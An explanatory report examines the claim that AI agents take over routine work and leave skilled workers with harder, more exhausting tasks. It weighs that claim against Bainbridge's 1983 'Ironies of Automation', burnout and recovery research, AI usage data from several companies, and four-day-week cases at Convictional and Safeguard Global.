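# AI Agents, Harder Remaining Tasks and Exhaustion Among Skilled Workers

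## What is being claimed about AI, hard tasks and exhaustion?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks of several steps with limited human direction. Some programmers and customer service staff who work with agents say the software now does the routine parts of their job and leaves them the difficult decisions, the exceptions and the checking. They find this more tiring than their job was before, even though the AI does more of the work. Much of today's argument comes from psychologists' research in the early 1980s on a version of this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits.

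Agents are new in that they can carry out many steps of a task from one instruction. For example, an insurance claims handler may have a claim for a burst pipe. An autocomplete tool suggests the next few words as the handler types a letter to the customer. A chatbot writes the whole letter if the handler pastes in the facts and asks for it, then stops. An agent told to "settle this claim" checks that the policy covers water damage, compares the plumber's invoice with usual prices, asks the customer for a missing photograph, calculates the payment, and then either pays or asks the handler for approval.

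*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the same distinction between a basic chatbot, which gives a single output in response to a query, and an agent, which carries out many steps that nobody programmed one by one. When an agent settles a claim, the handler has a chain of actions to check instead of a single letter, and some of those actions have already moved money. The handler is now an overseer as well as a user. "Supervision" here means the human work of instructing an agent, watching it, checking its output and correcting it. "Remaining tasks" are the parts of a job that people still do after AI has taken over others.

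### Four statements inside one claim

Employers present AI agents as good for workers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI promises to free workers from grunt work*, quotes Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, on how agents free staff to speed up projects and spend more effort on customers. Some people who work with agents describe the work as tiring. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly recounts that Steve Yegge, a programmer who builds software for running many coding agents at once, complained to him that AI solves the easy problems and leaves only hard ones. O'Reilly compared this to a bike ride that is all hills, and Yegge, who now naps every day, agreed. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First*, reports that during months of running agents, on some days in more than 50 threads, output rose, energy fell and "deciding"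 became the only job left.

These are enthusiasts who chose to work this way, so their accounts illustrate the claim without showing how common the experience is. To test it, one has to take it apart:

1. AI takes the easier tasks.
2. The freed time goes to harder tasks and to supervision.
3. The new mix of work makes people more exhausted.
4. The job then needs higher qualifications.

Each of these four claims can be true while the next is false, so evidence for the first is not evidence for all four.

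The first claim depends on whom the tasks are "easier" for. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) records AI systems surpassing expert scores on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, which few people would find easy. Those tasks are clearly specified and have answers that someone can check. AI may well take well-defined tasks first, including some that are hard for people.

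Suppose the first statement is true, and the agent settles thirty plain claims out of the handler's forty. The handler could spend the freed hours on the ten disputed claims and on watching the agent, but also on thirty more plain claims from a colleague who has left, on meetings, or on leaving work earlier. In Kemp (2026), *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, a report from the polling company Gallup, frequent AI users say they spend less time searching and writing, yet most report no change in mental effort. These are self-reports, and a minority may still be strained. But if searching and writing count as the easier tasks, the results roughly fit a case where the first statement is true and the third is false for most workers. Margondai and colleagues also find the second statement unproven on a large scale. Experiments suggest that the human role is shifting towards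 specifying and verifying, but labour-market data barely show such a shift.

Harder work also does not necessarily cause more exhaustion. A claims handler might spend the whole day on disputed claims and be no more tired than before, perhaps because the routine claims were the tiring ones. Jessica Watrous, a psychologist at the mental health company Modern Health, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that burnout can accompany constant repetitive work as well as constant high-level work. If so, difficulty alone does not determine whether replacing routine tasks with harder ones leaves people better or worse off.

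The fourth statement, about qualifications, depends on the second and has little to do with whether anyone is exhausted. A handler who approves four hundred agent payments a day may be worn out in a job that a newcomer could learn in a week. An employer might also start asking for legal training because only the disputed claims remain, and the people with that training might be well rested.

### What counts as exhaustion, and what counts as deskilling

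"Exhausted" covers at least two conditions. Mental fatigue is a short-term drop in the capacity to concentrate and decide, caused by sustained mental effort. Burnout is a chronic response to work stress, marked by exhaustion, negative feelings about work and reduced effectiveness. Bakker and de Vries (2020), in *Job Demands–Resources theory and self-regulation*, place the two on one continuum. It runs from tiredness after a hard day, which disappears with a short rest, to severe exhaustion that builds up under prolonged high demands and needs a long recovery. Severe exhaustion often comes with low mood and trouble thinking clearly. Between these extremes, mild complaints can last for years.

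After a week with agents, Jozefiak no longer wants to play a strategy game in the evening. This describes mental fatigue rather than burnout, though on Bakker and de Vries's account fatigue can become burnout if the demands continue and recovery keeps failing. A Harvard Business Review article, reposted by beSpacific as *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), distinguishes more sharply between burnout and acute fatigue from intensive AI supervision. Its opening notes that earlier studies found AI use both relieving and worsening burnout. A survey that measures only fatigue or only burnout can therefore miss a change in the other.

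Work intensification means more effort, a faster pace or more simultaneous demands within each working hour, rather than longer hours. It offers a rival explanation for the same tiredness. In Yegge's description, relayed by O'Reilly, a programmer who is bored while one agent works starts another, and soon six are running and one of them is always finished and waiting. None of their tasks has to be hard. The engineer Francesco Bonacci, quoted in the Harvard Business Review article, was exhausted "not from the work itself, but from the managing of the work". Much of the testimony for the "all hills" claim is about the number of simultaneous tasks at least as much as their difficulty. An employer trying to fix the problem would need to know which is the cause, because easier tasks would do little for someone with fifty running at once.

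"Deskilling" can mean that a job comes to require less skill, or that a person loses skill through lack of practice. The skill a job requires can rise while the worker's own skill falls. If the agent takes the simple claims, the handler's job may require more skill than before, while the handler slowly gets worse at reading policies because they no longer work through a simple one from start to finish. How often workers lose skill this way is disputed.

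### Demands and resources

The job demands-resources model is the standard tool for thinking about when work exhausts people. Demands are parts of a job that require sustained physical, emotional or cognitive effort, such as workload, time pressure or conflicting instructions. Resources help people reach their goals and develop, and include control over how to do the work, feedback, support from colleagues and a chance to use a variety of skills. Demands drain energy, while resources motivate people and reduce the effect of demands. *The job demands-resources model of burnout* (2001) tested the idea on 374 workers in human services, industry and transport. Demands were mainly associated with exhaustion and a lack of resources with disengagement, and the pattern was much the same in all three groups. Bakker and de Vries cite a later study in which work overload did not lead to more burnout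 among employees who had autonomy, feedback, social support or a good relationship with their supervisor. They also criticize most burnout research for using weak designs, which is a reason to treat the model as a guide to possible causes of exhaustion rather than as a law.

The model gives no fixed answer on the third statement, because its prediction depends on the handler's control and support. A day of disputed claims raises cognitive demand, but the model would predict little lasting harm if the handler can also decide the order of work, take an extra day over a bad case and ask a colleague. It would predict more harm if the same claims came in a queue whose pace the agent sets. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, a systematic review, extends the model along these lines. In its framework, AI can add demands, supply resources or change who has control.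 Added demands and changes in control may go with more burnout, and added resources may go with less. The review describes these pathways as derived from theory, so they are possibilities rather than established causes.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The idea that automation leaves people the hard part has a well-known source in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper by a psychologist at University College London. The paper dealt mainly with industrial process plants, where an operator in a control room keeps temperatures, flows and pressures within limits.

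The designer of an automatic system tends to regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to remove the operator. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer cannot think how to automate. These are, in Bainbridge's words, "an arbitrary collection of tasks", since nobody chose them to make a sensible job or to suit a human being. The designer may also have given little thought to supporting the person who does them.

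The operator's remaining work is to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced.

An operator who takes over from automation needs skills that the automation has stopped them from practising. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth. An expert who has spent months watching a screen may have become inexperienced again. Their knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

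Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over suddenly, without that preparation, must act on very little information. Because takeovers happen when something unusual is going on, the operator needs more skill and a lighter load than average, but is likely to have neither.

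Monitoring is also difficult. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display on which very little happens. Making operators write a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company also asks the operator to judge whether the computer is doing the job properly, although it installed the computer because the computer does the job better than the operator. When rules fully specify the decisions, the computer applies them faster than anyone can follow, so the operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

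Bainbridge called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire or keep the abilities that the responsibility requires. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators switched the process back to manual. Two conclusions from this reappear in the debate about AI. Removing the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder, and the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in training the human.

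The paper describes both meanings of deskilling: a job reduced to monitoring, and a person who gets out of practice. It covers exhaustion much less, and its evidence does not favour the simple version of the popular claim. Bainbridge summarised a preliminary study from 1979 in which complex processes, clear information and good control were all associated with low stress and good health among operators. Fast-moving processes were associated with high stress, as were frequent actions that operators could not make directly on the controls. These are correlations from a few control systems.

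### From the control room to the office

Modern writers apply the 1983 paper to AI agents. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, applies it to white-collar work in which agents act and a human monitors them, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight wears down the abilities it depends on. Some of the argument transfers well. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering with agents, recommends a similar division of labour, in which agents do routine triage and preliminary review while people resolve ambiguities, judge outcomes and approve risky steps. The same passage warns that automation can leave people with the rare and difficult cases but without the routine practice they need to handle them. One difference from 1983 is that someone has deliberately chosen which tasks to leave to people.

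Lacking a picture of the situation is also a problem when people take over work from AI agents. A claims handler who first sees a file when the agent fails to complete it has to reconstruct everything the agent did. Mitchell and colleagues point to developers who have become so distant from the code they must review that even simple faults are hard to find and fix.

Other parts of Bainbridge's argument apply mainly to control rooms. Fine manual timing has no real counterpart in a claims office. The half-hour limit applies to watching for something that almost never happens, whereas people who supervise agents more often face a steady stream of outputs and requests for approval. A disputed claim can also usually be left for a while, unlike a chemical process. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers without time pressure, but had trouble under it. In an office, much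 of that pressure comes from targets and deadlines, which managers can change.

No claims handler can verify hundreds of settlements as fast as an agent makes them. But a disputed claim seldom comes down to rules that a computer can apply better than a person, so a handler with enough time may still contribute something useful to the check.

Bainbridge also conceded that when alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of experience controlling and thinking about the process as part of their normal work, a point often missing from the popular claim. An agent that hands over ten disputed claims a day keeps its handler in practice but may tire them, while one that hands over a single claim a month leaves the handler rested but out of practice. Exhaustion from hard cases and loss of the skill to handle them are both plausible results of automation, but for any one skill they are unlikely to be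 at their worst in the same job.

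## Does AI take the easy part of skilled jobs?

The first of the four statements, that AI takes the easier tasks, is only partly true. People hand a lot of tedious office work to AI, but they also use it heavily for analysis, programming and writing, which usually need more schooling than the average task in the economy. The statement is more accurate for the tasks people hand over entirely than for all the tasks in which they use AI.

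It also depends on what "easy" means. The difficulty of a task is how much mental effort it takes a competent person, and how often that person gets it wrong. Its education level is the schooling that people who do it normally have. Tedium is how repetitive and dull it is. Ease of checking is how quickly someone can tell whether the result is right. For the insurance claims handler, these might look as follows:

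| Task | Difficulty | Education level | Tedium | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching 300 payments to invoices | Low | Low | High | High, because the totals must agree |
| Summarising a 90-page engineer's report on subsidence | Medium | High | High | Low, without reading the report |
| Finding the error in a spreadsheet formula | High | Medium | Medium | High, by running it again |
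| Telling a bereaved customer that the policy will not pay | High | Low | Low | Low |

An agent that took over the payments and the engineer's report would leave this handler with the formula and the phone call. The job would nominally require less schooling, but the handler's day might well be harder. Most available data measure either the education a job requires or its difficulty, but not both, and researchers have measured education level most directly.

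### What is left if the covered tasks disappear

In *Economic primitives*, the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) estimated how jobs would change if they lost the tasks people already bring to its Claude models. The company took a million conversations from its consumer service in November 2025 and matched them to O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation into short task descriptions.

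O\*NET gives no education level for individual tasks, so Anthropic trained a statistical model to predict one from the wording. The model learned from the usual schooling in each occupation, and it predicts more schooling for tasks whose descriptions resemble those in highly educated occupations. Legal secretaries, for example, typically have 12 years of schooling. One of their tasks is searching publications and databases for laws and court decisions relevant to a case, and the model predicted 17.7 years for it because it resembles the work of lawyers and paralegals.

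Anthropic then removed the covered tasks from each occupation and looked at the average education level of the remaining tasks. Covered tasks averaged 14.4 years of education, about the level of a two-year US college degree, compared with 13.2 years for all tasks in the economy. Removing them would on average leave less-skilled work, the opposite of the popular claim.

The two averages alone do not prove this, because lawyers could be using Claude only for their simplest tasks, and those tasks could still need more schooling than the average task in the economy. The deletion step is more informative because it compares tasks within the same occupation. Its results vary by job. A travel agent would lose planning and selling tour packages (13.5 years of schooling) and working out what a trip costs (13.4), and would keep printing tickets (12.0) and collecting payment (11.5). Technical writers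 and several kinds of teacher would also be left with less skilled work. Property managers would be left with more highly skilled work. They would lose keeping sales records (12.8) and comparing rents with the market (12.6), and keep securing loans, negotiating with architects and meeting boards.

Only the property manager would be left with mostly hard tasks, something like O'Reilly's bike ride that is all hills. The travel agent would be left with the easier ones. Anthropic describes cases like the property manager's as rarer.

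The estimate has several weaknesses. It is based on conversations from one company's users, about a third of which concerned computing and mathematics. It also treats every covered task as gone, although in 52% of the conversations people were learning, getting feedback or working through a task together with Claude. A travel agent who plans itineraries in these ways would be counted as no longer planning them. The estimate removes tasks regardless of how well Claude did them. Claude's success rate was 66% on college-level requests and 70% on those needing less than a high school education, and Anthropic notes that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks. Experts might therefore keep those tasks, or spend their time judging Claude's attempts at them. In its shorter summary of the results, Anthropic (2026) says it is not necessarily predicting that deskilling will occur, since the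 labour market could adjust in ways the estimate does not account for.

The number of tasks AI can do is also a poor measure of the hours they take. When Anthropic weighted tasks by time and by Claude's success rate, it found that radiologists were more affected than a simple count suggested. Claude could not do their hands-on and administrative work, but it did well on their two most time-consuming tasks, interpreting images and writing reports. Few people would consider interpreting images the easy part of radiology. Microbiologists spent the most time on laboratory research, which Claude did not cover.

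Schooling is also a poor measure of some skills. The model gives a low figure for connecting wires to circuit breakers, an electrician's task that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson would count as highly expert.

*Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026), found that use had spread to lower-paid tasks by February. The average US wage for the matched tasks fell slightly, from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, and the schooling needed to understand a typical user's request fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. Some of this change came from casual questions about sport, products and home maintenance. The tasks still tended to need more education than average.

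In the main text of the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) gives no new deletion estimate but reports that people stay closely involved in better-paid work. In conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations, users took about one and a half times as many turns as in the worst-paid third, and Claude also wrote more per turn. This fits poorly with the assumption that high-skill tasks simply leave the job.

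### Using AI for a task and handing it over

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 15 million interactions with Google's AI from two weeks in April 2026 and sorted the work-related ones by type of task. Routine tasks are those that someone could write down completely as a set of rules. Non-routine cognitive tasks, which need judgement, problem-solving or creativity, make up 35% of the tasks in O\*NET but 65% of the work interactions.

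However, users wanted the AI to do the whole task in fewer than 10% of those non-routine conversations. Mostly they asked for a partial draft, a review, ideas or information. For routine cognitive tasks, users wanted the AI to do the whole task in more than a quarter of conversations. This difference is probably the best support for the popular claim in the usage data, since it suggests that people consult AI about work that needs judgement and are more willing to hand over routine work entirely. Even so, in most conversations about routine work, users didn't ask the AI to do the whole task.

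Iscenko and colleagues also scored each task for expertise, based on how rare and specialised the words in its description are. AI use was highest, relative to the number of such tasks in the economy, for cognitive tasks with low expertise scores, such as rewriting news reports and writing specifications for goods to be bought. Their sample excludes Google's agentic coding tools and businesses' paid use of its models through its programming interface, where users are perhaps most likely to hand over whole tasks. An AI model read summaries of grouped conversations and labelled what users wanted, and the researchers call this part preliminary.

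The education level of a request does not seem to predict delegation in the same way. In its January edition, Anthropic found almost no relationship between that level and whether users delegated the task or worked on it with the AI. The two companies have different users and definitions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people decide what to delegate for other reasons.

Workers choose which tasks to give AI partly by how tedious the tasks are and how easy the results are to check. In a survey reported by Stanford University (2025), workers welcomed automation that would free time for higher-value work (69.4%) or make their tasks less repetitive (46.6%). Their examples included scheduling appointments and correcting errors in records. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic found that engineers tended to delegate tasks that were easy to verify, low-stakes or boring. Most employees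 said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

A task that is easy to check can be very hard to do, such as finding the fault in a spreadsheet formula. If people give AI the tasks that are easy to check, they will be left with tasks where it is hard to tell whether the work is good, and some of those will take little effort or schooling.

The tasks people give an office agent fit this fairly well. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with an agent for general office work. A third of the sessions were for business operations, such as merging scattered updates into one report, building checklists for new staff and reconciling spreadsheets. Another 16% were for drafts, slide decks, posts and proposals. Anthropic calls this "the work around the work", because it belongs to many jobs and is rarely anyone's main responsibility.

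Software developers are different because they use the company's coding agent for the core of their job, which is building, debugging and releasing code, whereas a lawyer might use an agent to format documents. Anthropic suggests that the lawyer will then have more time for challenging cases, but a count of agent sessions cannot confirm this because nobody recorded what the lawyer did next.

### How many workers delegate, and whether it saves time

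Using AI at work is now common in the United States. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about 55% of workers said in March that they had used it on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. Delegating tasks to AI is less common. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for the research group Epoch AI. It covered 1,106 employed adults, in a sample designed to represent the US workforce. One in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The tasks most often moved to AI in this way were data analysis (7.1% of respondents), reading work documents (5.7%) and record-keeping (5.3%).

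This differs from the popular claim that workers hand off their own routine tasks to AI. Someone who used to send figures to an analyst and now sends them to an AI still has all of their own easy work. The analyst may have lost some easy work, or the interesting part of the job.

Respondents also reported their own use of AI across ten tasks, and their answers do not support the idea that AI starts with the dull ones. Among people who design computer systems or software, 57% used AI for that task. Among people who maintain records, presumably one of the more tedious tasks, only 25% did, the lowest share of the ten. AI rarely did most or all of the work on a task. The highest share was 10%, among people who design systems or software.

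Workers saved time on 37% of the tasks in which AI did part of the work, and on 53% of those in which it did most or all. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, and the share was similar whether AI did a little or a lot. Dealing with the AI may have caused the delay, but Epoch AI points out that people might also be doing more of the task, or doing it better, because AI freed them to.

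Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. They used only 6% with no change at all, so they were still reading most of what the AI produced closely enough to alter something.

### Longer tasks and a moving boundary

If AI took the easy tasks and left the hard ones, one might expect it to do well on short tasks and fail on long ones. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, using 6,648 tasks from O\*NET. They wrote up to two realistic examples of each task and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the work then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale of 1 to 9. They rated 60% of answers 7 or above, which meant that a manager would accept them without edits, but only 27% as better than an average worker's.

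To relate success to length, they fitted this equation, where *p* is the probability of an acceptable answer and *T* is the time the task takes a person:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β · log₁₀(*T*)

The slope β measures how much the odds of success change when a task becomes ten times longer. The estimate was −0.27, which means that making a task ten times longer would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. The research organisation METR had found a much steeper slope of −1.08 on a set of research and programming tasks, which would lower the same rate to about 34%. Mertens and colleagues found that errors in the reported task lengths would have to be implausibly large to explain the gap. They think the kind of task matters more, because METR's tasks mostly had one right answer, while theirs were open-ended office work.

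The type of work mattered more than length. Success rates ranged from about 50% on legal tasks to 69% on the text-based parts of installation and repair work, with business and financial operations at 56% and office and administrative support at 64%. These figures give the popular claim mild support, since AI did only somewhat better on clerical work than on professional work.

Task length is only a rough measure of difficulty, since some tasks take all day because they are repetitive. The test was also easier for the models than office work would be. Every prompt contained all the information needed, which a real claims file seldom does. The models wrote a single answer of up to 700 words and did not act as agents, and the researchers had already excluded tasks where AI seemed unlikely to save at least 10% of the time.

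Even with those reservations, the flat slope affects which work is left to people. Suppose an agent attempts all forty of the handler's claims and gets a third wrong. It will fail on some five-minute claims and succeed on some that would have taken the handler a day. The handler therefore cannot keep the long claims and trust the agent with the short ones, and has to check all forty to find the mistakes. For the best models in the study, which ran to the third quarter of 2025, predicted success reached 80% only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

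The range of tasks that AI does well is also growing. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to above 70%, and newer models improved by about the same amount on short tasks as on long ones. Mertens and colleagues project that success rates on most of these tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030 if that pace continues. They treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. A worker who moves to text-based tasks that AI currently does badly may have to move again within a few years.

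Something similar is happening in programming, where agents are furthest along. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the estimated price that the average session's work would fetch on a freelance marketplace rose by 27%. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Planning can be the easier part. Deciding that a website needs a booking form takes less skill than programming one, but deciding how a bank should replace its payment system takes a great deal of skill.

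## Why might a day made up only of hard tasks be more tiring?

The usual explanation is that routine tasks also give people some rest. Someone who sorts an inbox between two difficult decisions is still working, but recovers a little. If an agent sorts the inbox and the person makes a third difficult decision instead, their average hour takes more effort and they lose that chance to recover. The increase in effort follows directly from replacing an easy task with a hard one, but it is much less certain that easy work restores people, because researchers have mostly studied actual breaks.

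The psychotherapist Amy Morin told Quiroz-Gutierrez that boring, repetitive tasks give the brain a break, and that people who do high-level tasks all day run out of energy much faster. Rock and Weller (2026) also write in *AI is frying our brains* that doing only high-level work is very taxing, but they give no data on this.

### Recovery during the working day

Most of the theory comes from the effort-recovery model, which Meijman and Mulder set out in a 1998 handbook chapter on workload. Effort at work produces "load reactions", such as fatigue and physiological activation. These fade once the demands stop, as long as the person also stops using the mental and physical systems that the work strained. *Daily Effect of Recovery on Exhaustion* explains that if the demands return before the person has recovered, the person has to put in extra effort to keep performing well, and load reactions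 can build up.

On this account, people can recover while still working. Suppose a claims handler has spent an hour weighing two contradictory witness statements, which strains working memory and judgement. Refilling the printer uses neither, so both can recover. Matching payments to invoices needs little judgement but does need attention, so it would probably be a partial rest. Another disputed claim would give no rest, because it would strain both again.

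Researchers call recovery during working hours "internal" and recovery afterwards "external". *Recovery as an explanatory mechanism in the relation between acute stress reactions* (2006) argues that people need more external recovery when they get too little internal recovery. Long hours and brooding about work can then interfere with external recovery. However, most research has dealt with evenings and other free time. *Job crafting promotes internal recovery state, especially in jobs that demand self-control* notes that recovery within the working day has received little attention, yet the argument about AI depends on that part of the theory.

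Recovery may also help explain why control over the order of tasks protects people from exhaustion. According to *Sedentary work and participation in leisure–time physical activity*, employees with more control can switch to less demanding tasks when they feel the need, and so recover at work. A handler with a pile of invoices can save them for the half hour after a distressing phone call. If an agent matches the invoices overnight, the handler loses that option. A colleague who has always had to take claims in queue order loses much less, because they could never choose when to do the easy work.

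### What short breaks do

Short breaks seem to make people feel better. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples with a total of 2,335 participants. About half of the samples were made up of students. The breaks lasted between eight seconds and ten minutes. The paper reports each effect as *d*, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A *d* of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

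| Outcome | Samples | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vigour | 9 | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.55 |
| Less fatigue | 9 | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| Better performance | 15 | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.37 |

If fatigue follows a bell curve, a *d* of 0.35 means that the average person in the break group was less tired than about 64% of the comparison group. The effect of breaks on performance was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. People rated their own vigour and fatigue, and many of the studies described their methods in too little detail for anyone to judge the risk of bias.

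The evidence that breaks help is weaker for the kind of work that AI is supposed to leave to people. After demanding cognitive tasks, such as memory tests and mental arithmetic, breaks had no detectable effect on performance (*d* = −0.09) or on vigour (*d* = 0.07, from only two samples). Albulescu and colleagues suggest that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from such tasks. If so, a two-minute chore between hard decisions would do little to help with the next one, though an hour of easy work might still help.

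Studies of breaks in real workplaces are more encouraging. *Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings* describes a randomised study in which surgeons who took several short breaks during a three-hour operation felt less tired afterwards than surgeons who took none. Driving examiners who rested between tests felt more vigorous and less distressed at the end of an eight-hour day.

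This evidence is about breaks, and a routine task is not a break. In 19 of the 22 samples that Albulescu and colleagues combined, people did something unrelated to work during the pause. Only one sample had a purely work-related break and two mixed both kinds, so the researchers could not compare the two. They also cite earlier research in which work-related activities during short breaks were associated with lower well-being and worse mood, but those activities included helping a colleague and setting a new work goal, which aren't necessarily easy.

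The meta-analysis also casts doubt on the idea that routine work is restful. Some of the clearest benefits came when people took breaks to recover from typing and other office tasks, which increased their vigour (*d* = 0.45) and reduced their fatigue (*d* = 0.31).

Quiroz-Gutierrez cites research from the University of Texas at Austin as support for keeping undemanding duties. Each five minutes of low-effort, low-distraction pause raised productivity by 7.12%, whereas productivity fell after lunch breaks, apparently because people had to get back into the task. An easy task might keep someone engaged as those pauses did. But the researchers measured productivity rather than tiredness, and they again studied pauses, not easy tasks.

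### Easy work as a deliberate part of the day

The fullest case for easy work as rest predates today's AI. In *Enhancing Creativity Through “Mindless” Work*, Elsbach and Hargadon (2006) were concerned about professionals whose interesting, responsible jobs had become "relentlessly mindful" under time pressure and constant interruption. They proposed alternating demanding work with "mindless" work, which they defined as low in both cognitive difficulty and performance pressure, such as photocopying, cleaning laboratory equipment and filling supply cabinets. They suggest at least half an hour of it several times a week, a figure they take from anecdotes in the business press.

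They argue that easy work leaves attention free for other thoughts. It also feels safe, because almost anyone can do it well and doing so brings little status, and the lack of pressure improves people's mood. All three effects should help creativity.

Elsbach and Hargadon's argument against simply scheduling free time may be the most relevant part of their work today. Free time looks like idling, and people abandon it when they are busy. They cite a study of software engineers who liked their scheduled quiet time and found it useful, but began interrupting one another again under deadline pressure. The engineers had put the time they gained into their own deliverables. A chore is more likely to stay in the schedule because somebody needs it done. A weekly expenses report may therefore have protected an hour of low effort that no manager would have approved as rest. Once an agent writes the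 report, the employee loses that hour unless they ask for it.

But a lot of office drudgery would not qualify as mindless. Elsbach and Hargadon exclude boring work that needs concentration, such as running a machine that can injure an operator who daydreams. Reconciling accounts also needs concentration, because a clerk whose mind wanders will make mistakes. If agents take mostly work like this, people lose fewer restful hours than the popular argument assumes.

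Elsbach and Hargadon also did not test their proposal. They proposed an effect on creativity rather than exhaustion, and only for creative jobs with chronically high workloads.

### A worked example

The following example is invented, including its scale of effort. Before AI, someone works five routine hours at effort 2 and three hard hours at effort 5. An agent then takes over four of the routine hours. Multiplying hours by effort gives the total load for the day:

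| What happens to the four freed hours | Calculation | Total load | Hours worked | Average effort per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet: the day before AI | 5×2 + 3×5 | 25 | 8 | 3.1 |
| The worker gets them back | 1×2 + 3×5 | 17 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Hard work fills them | 1×2 + 7×5 | 37 | 8 | 4.6 |
| Two hours of checking at effort 4, two of rest | 1×2 + 3×5 + 2×4 | 25 | 6 | 4.2 |

Average effort rises by at least a third in every version of the day with AI. The total load falls by about a third, rises by about a half or stays the same, depending only on how the freed time is used. A worker can therefore be right that every working hour has become harder and still go home less tired. In this example, the worker could spend up to about an hour and a half of the four freed hours on extra hard work, and rest for the remainder, without exceeding the old total of 25.

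Simple addition leaves out recovery, since the seventh hard hour counts the same as the first. Suppose each hard hour adds one point more than the hard hour before it, unless routine work comes between them. The original day still totals 25 if the hard hours are spread out. The four-hour day rises only from 17 to 18 if its one routine hour falls between hard ones. The day full of hard work rises from 37 to 46, even with its routine hour in the middle. So if easy work restores people, losing it matters most to those whose employers fill the freed time with hard work.

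### One firm's four-day week

Journalists' example of this is Convictional, a small company that sells business decision-making software. According to Slashdot's *The Downside To Using AI for All Those Boring Tasks at Work*, a summary of a press article, chief executive Roger Kirkness noticed that intensive thinking filled his team's days once AI had taken over the menial work. By Friday, the 14 employees were mentally exhausted and unproductive. The company moved to a four-day week, and Kirkness says the same amount of work gets done. Juliet Schor, an economist and sociologist, says in the same article that businesses tend to reallocate the time AI saves, so people who used to "downshift" for data entry now must focus intensely for longer.

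This fits the recovery theory well, since tiredness seemed to build up over the week and an extra day off would give it time to fade. But accounts from the time of the decision differ in emphasis. Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (June 2025) reported that the firm, then with 12 employees, had moved to a 32-hour week without cutting pay, to keep people fresh for deep thinking. In his essay on the decision, Kirkness wrote that his goal was to maximise the team's productivity. He hoped that sharing the benefits of automation would make staff trust AI enough to adopt it faster, and said Schor's book on the four-day week had persuaded him. He compared knowledge workers to athletes who need recovery time, but did not mention a team already worn out by Friday. Convictional's staff policy, *Four Day Workweek* (2025), also treats intellectual burnout as something to prevent.

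These reasons can all be true at once. However, the account of exhausted Fridays comes from one executive's later recollection, and nobody published measurements of fatigue or output. The day off is also not guaranteed, since employees take turns on call on Fridays and the company expects extra hours when deadlines require them.

A shorter week can help people whatever was tiring them, so even if Convictional's staff did feel better afterwards, this would not show that losing routine work had tired them. Dolan (2025), in *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*, reports that a four-day week at full pay improved physical and mental health, apparently largely because people slept better and felt more able to do their jobs. Convictional's staff might have been tired by the AI itself, because supervising agents takes effort and Kirkness compared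 using the latest models to having "the fractured attention" of several engineers.

A second firm had the opposite experience. Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026) reports that some employees burned out after working longer hours from Monday to Thursday to get Friday off. Others worked on Fridays in secret, and the chief executive dropped the mandate. Fitting five days of work into four adds 25% to each day. Whether that is exhausting or painless might depend on how much people used to get done on Fridays.

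### When the hard part is the better part

The argument so far assumes that routine work takes little effort, but for some people it takes a lot. If the routine hours in the invented example took effort 4 instead of 2, the original day would total 35 and the day filled with hard work 39, so even filling the freed time with hard work would add only about a tenth to the total. Readers who commented on the Slashdot summary disagreed about how tiring routine work is. One called bureaucratic paperwork "always a decent distraction", while another, with 37 years in companies, said burnout came from grunt work.

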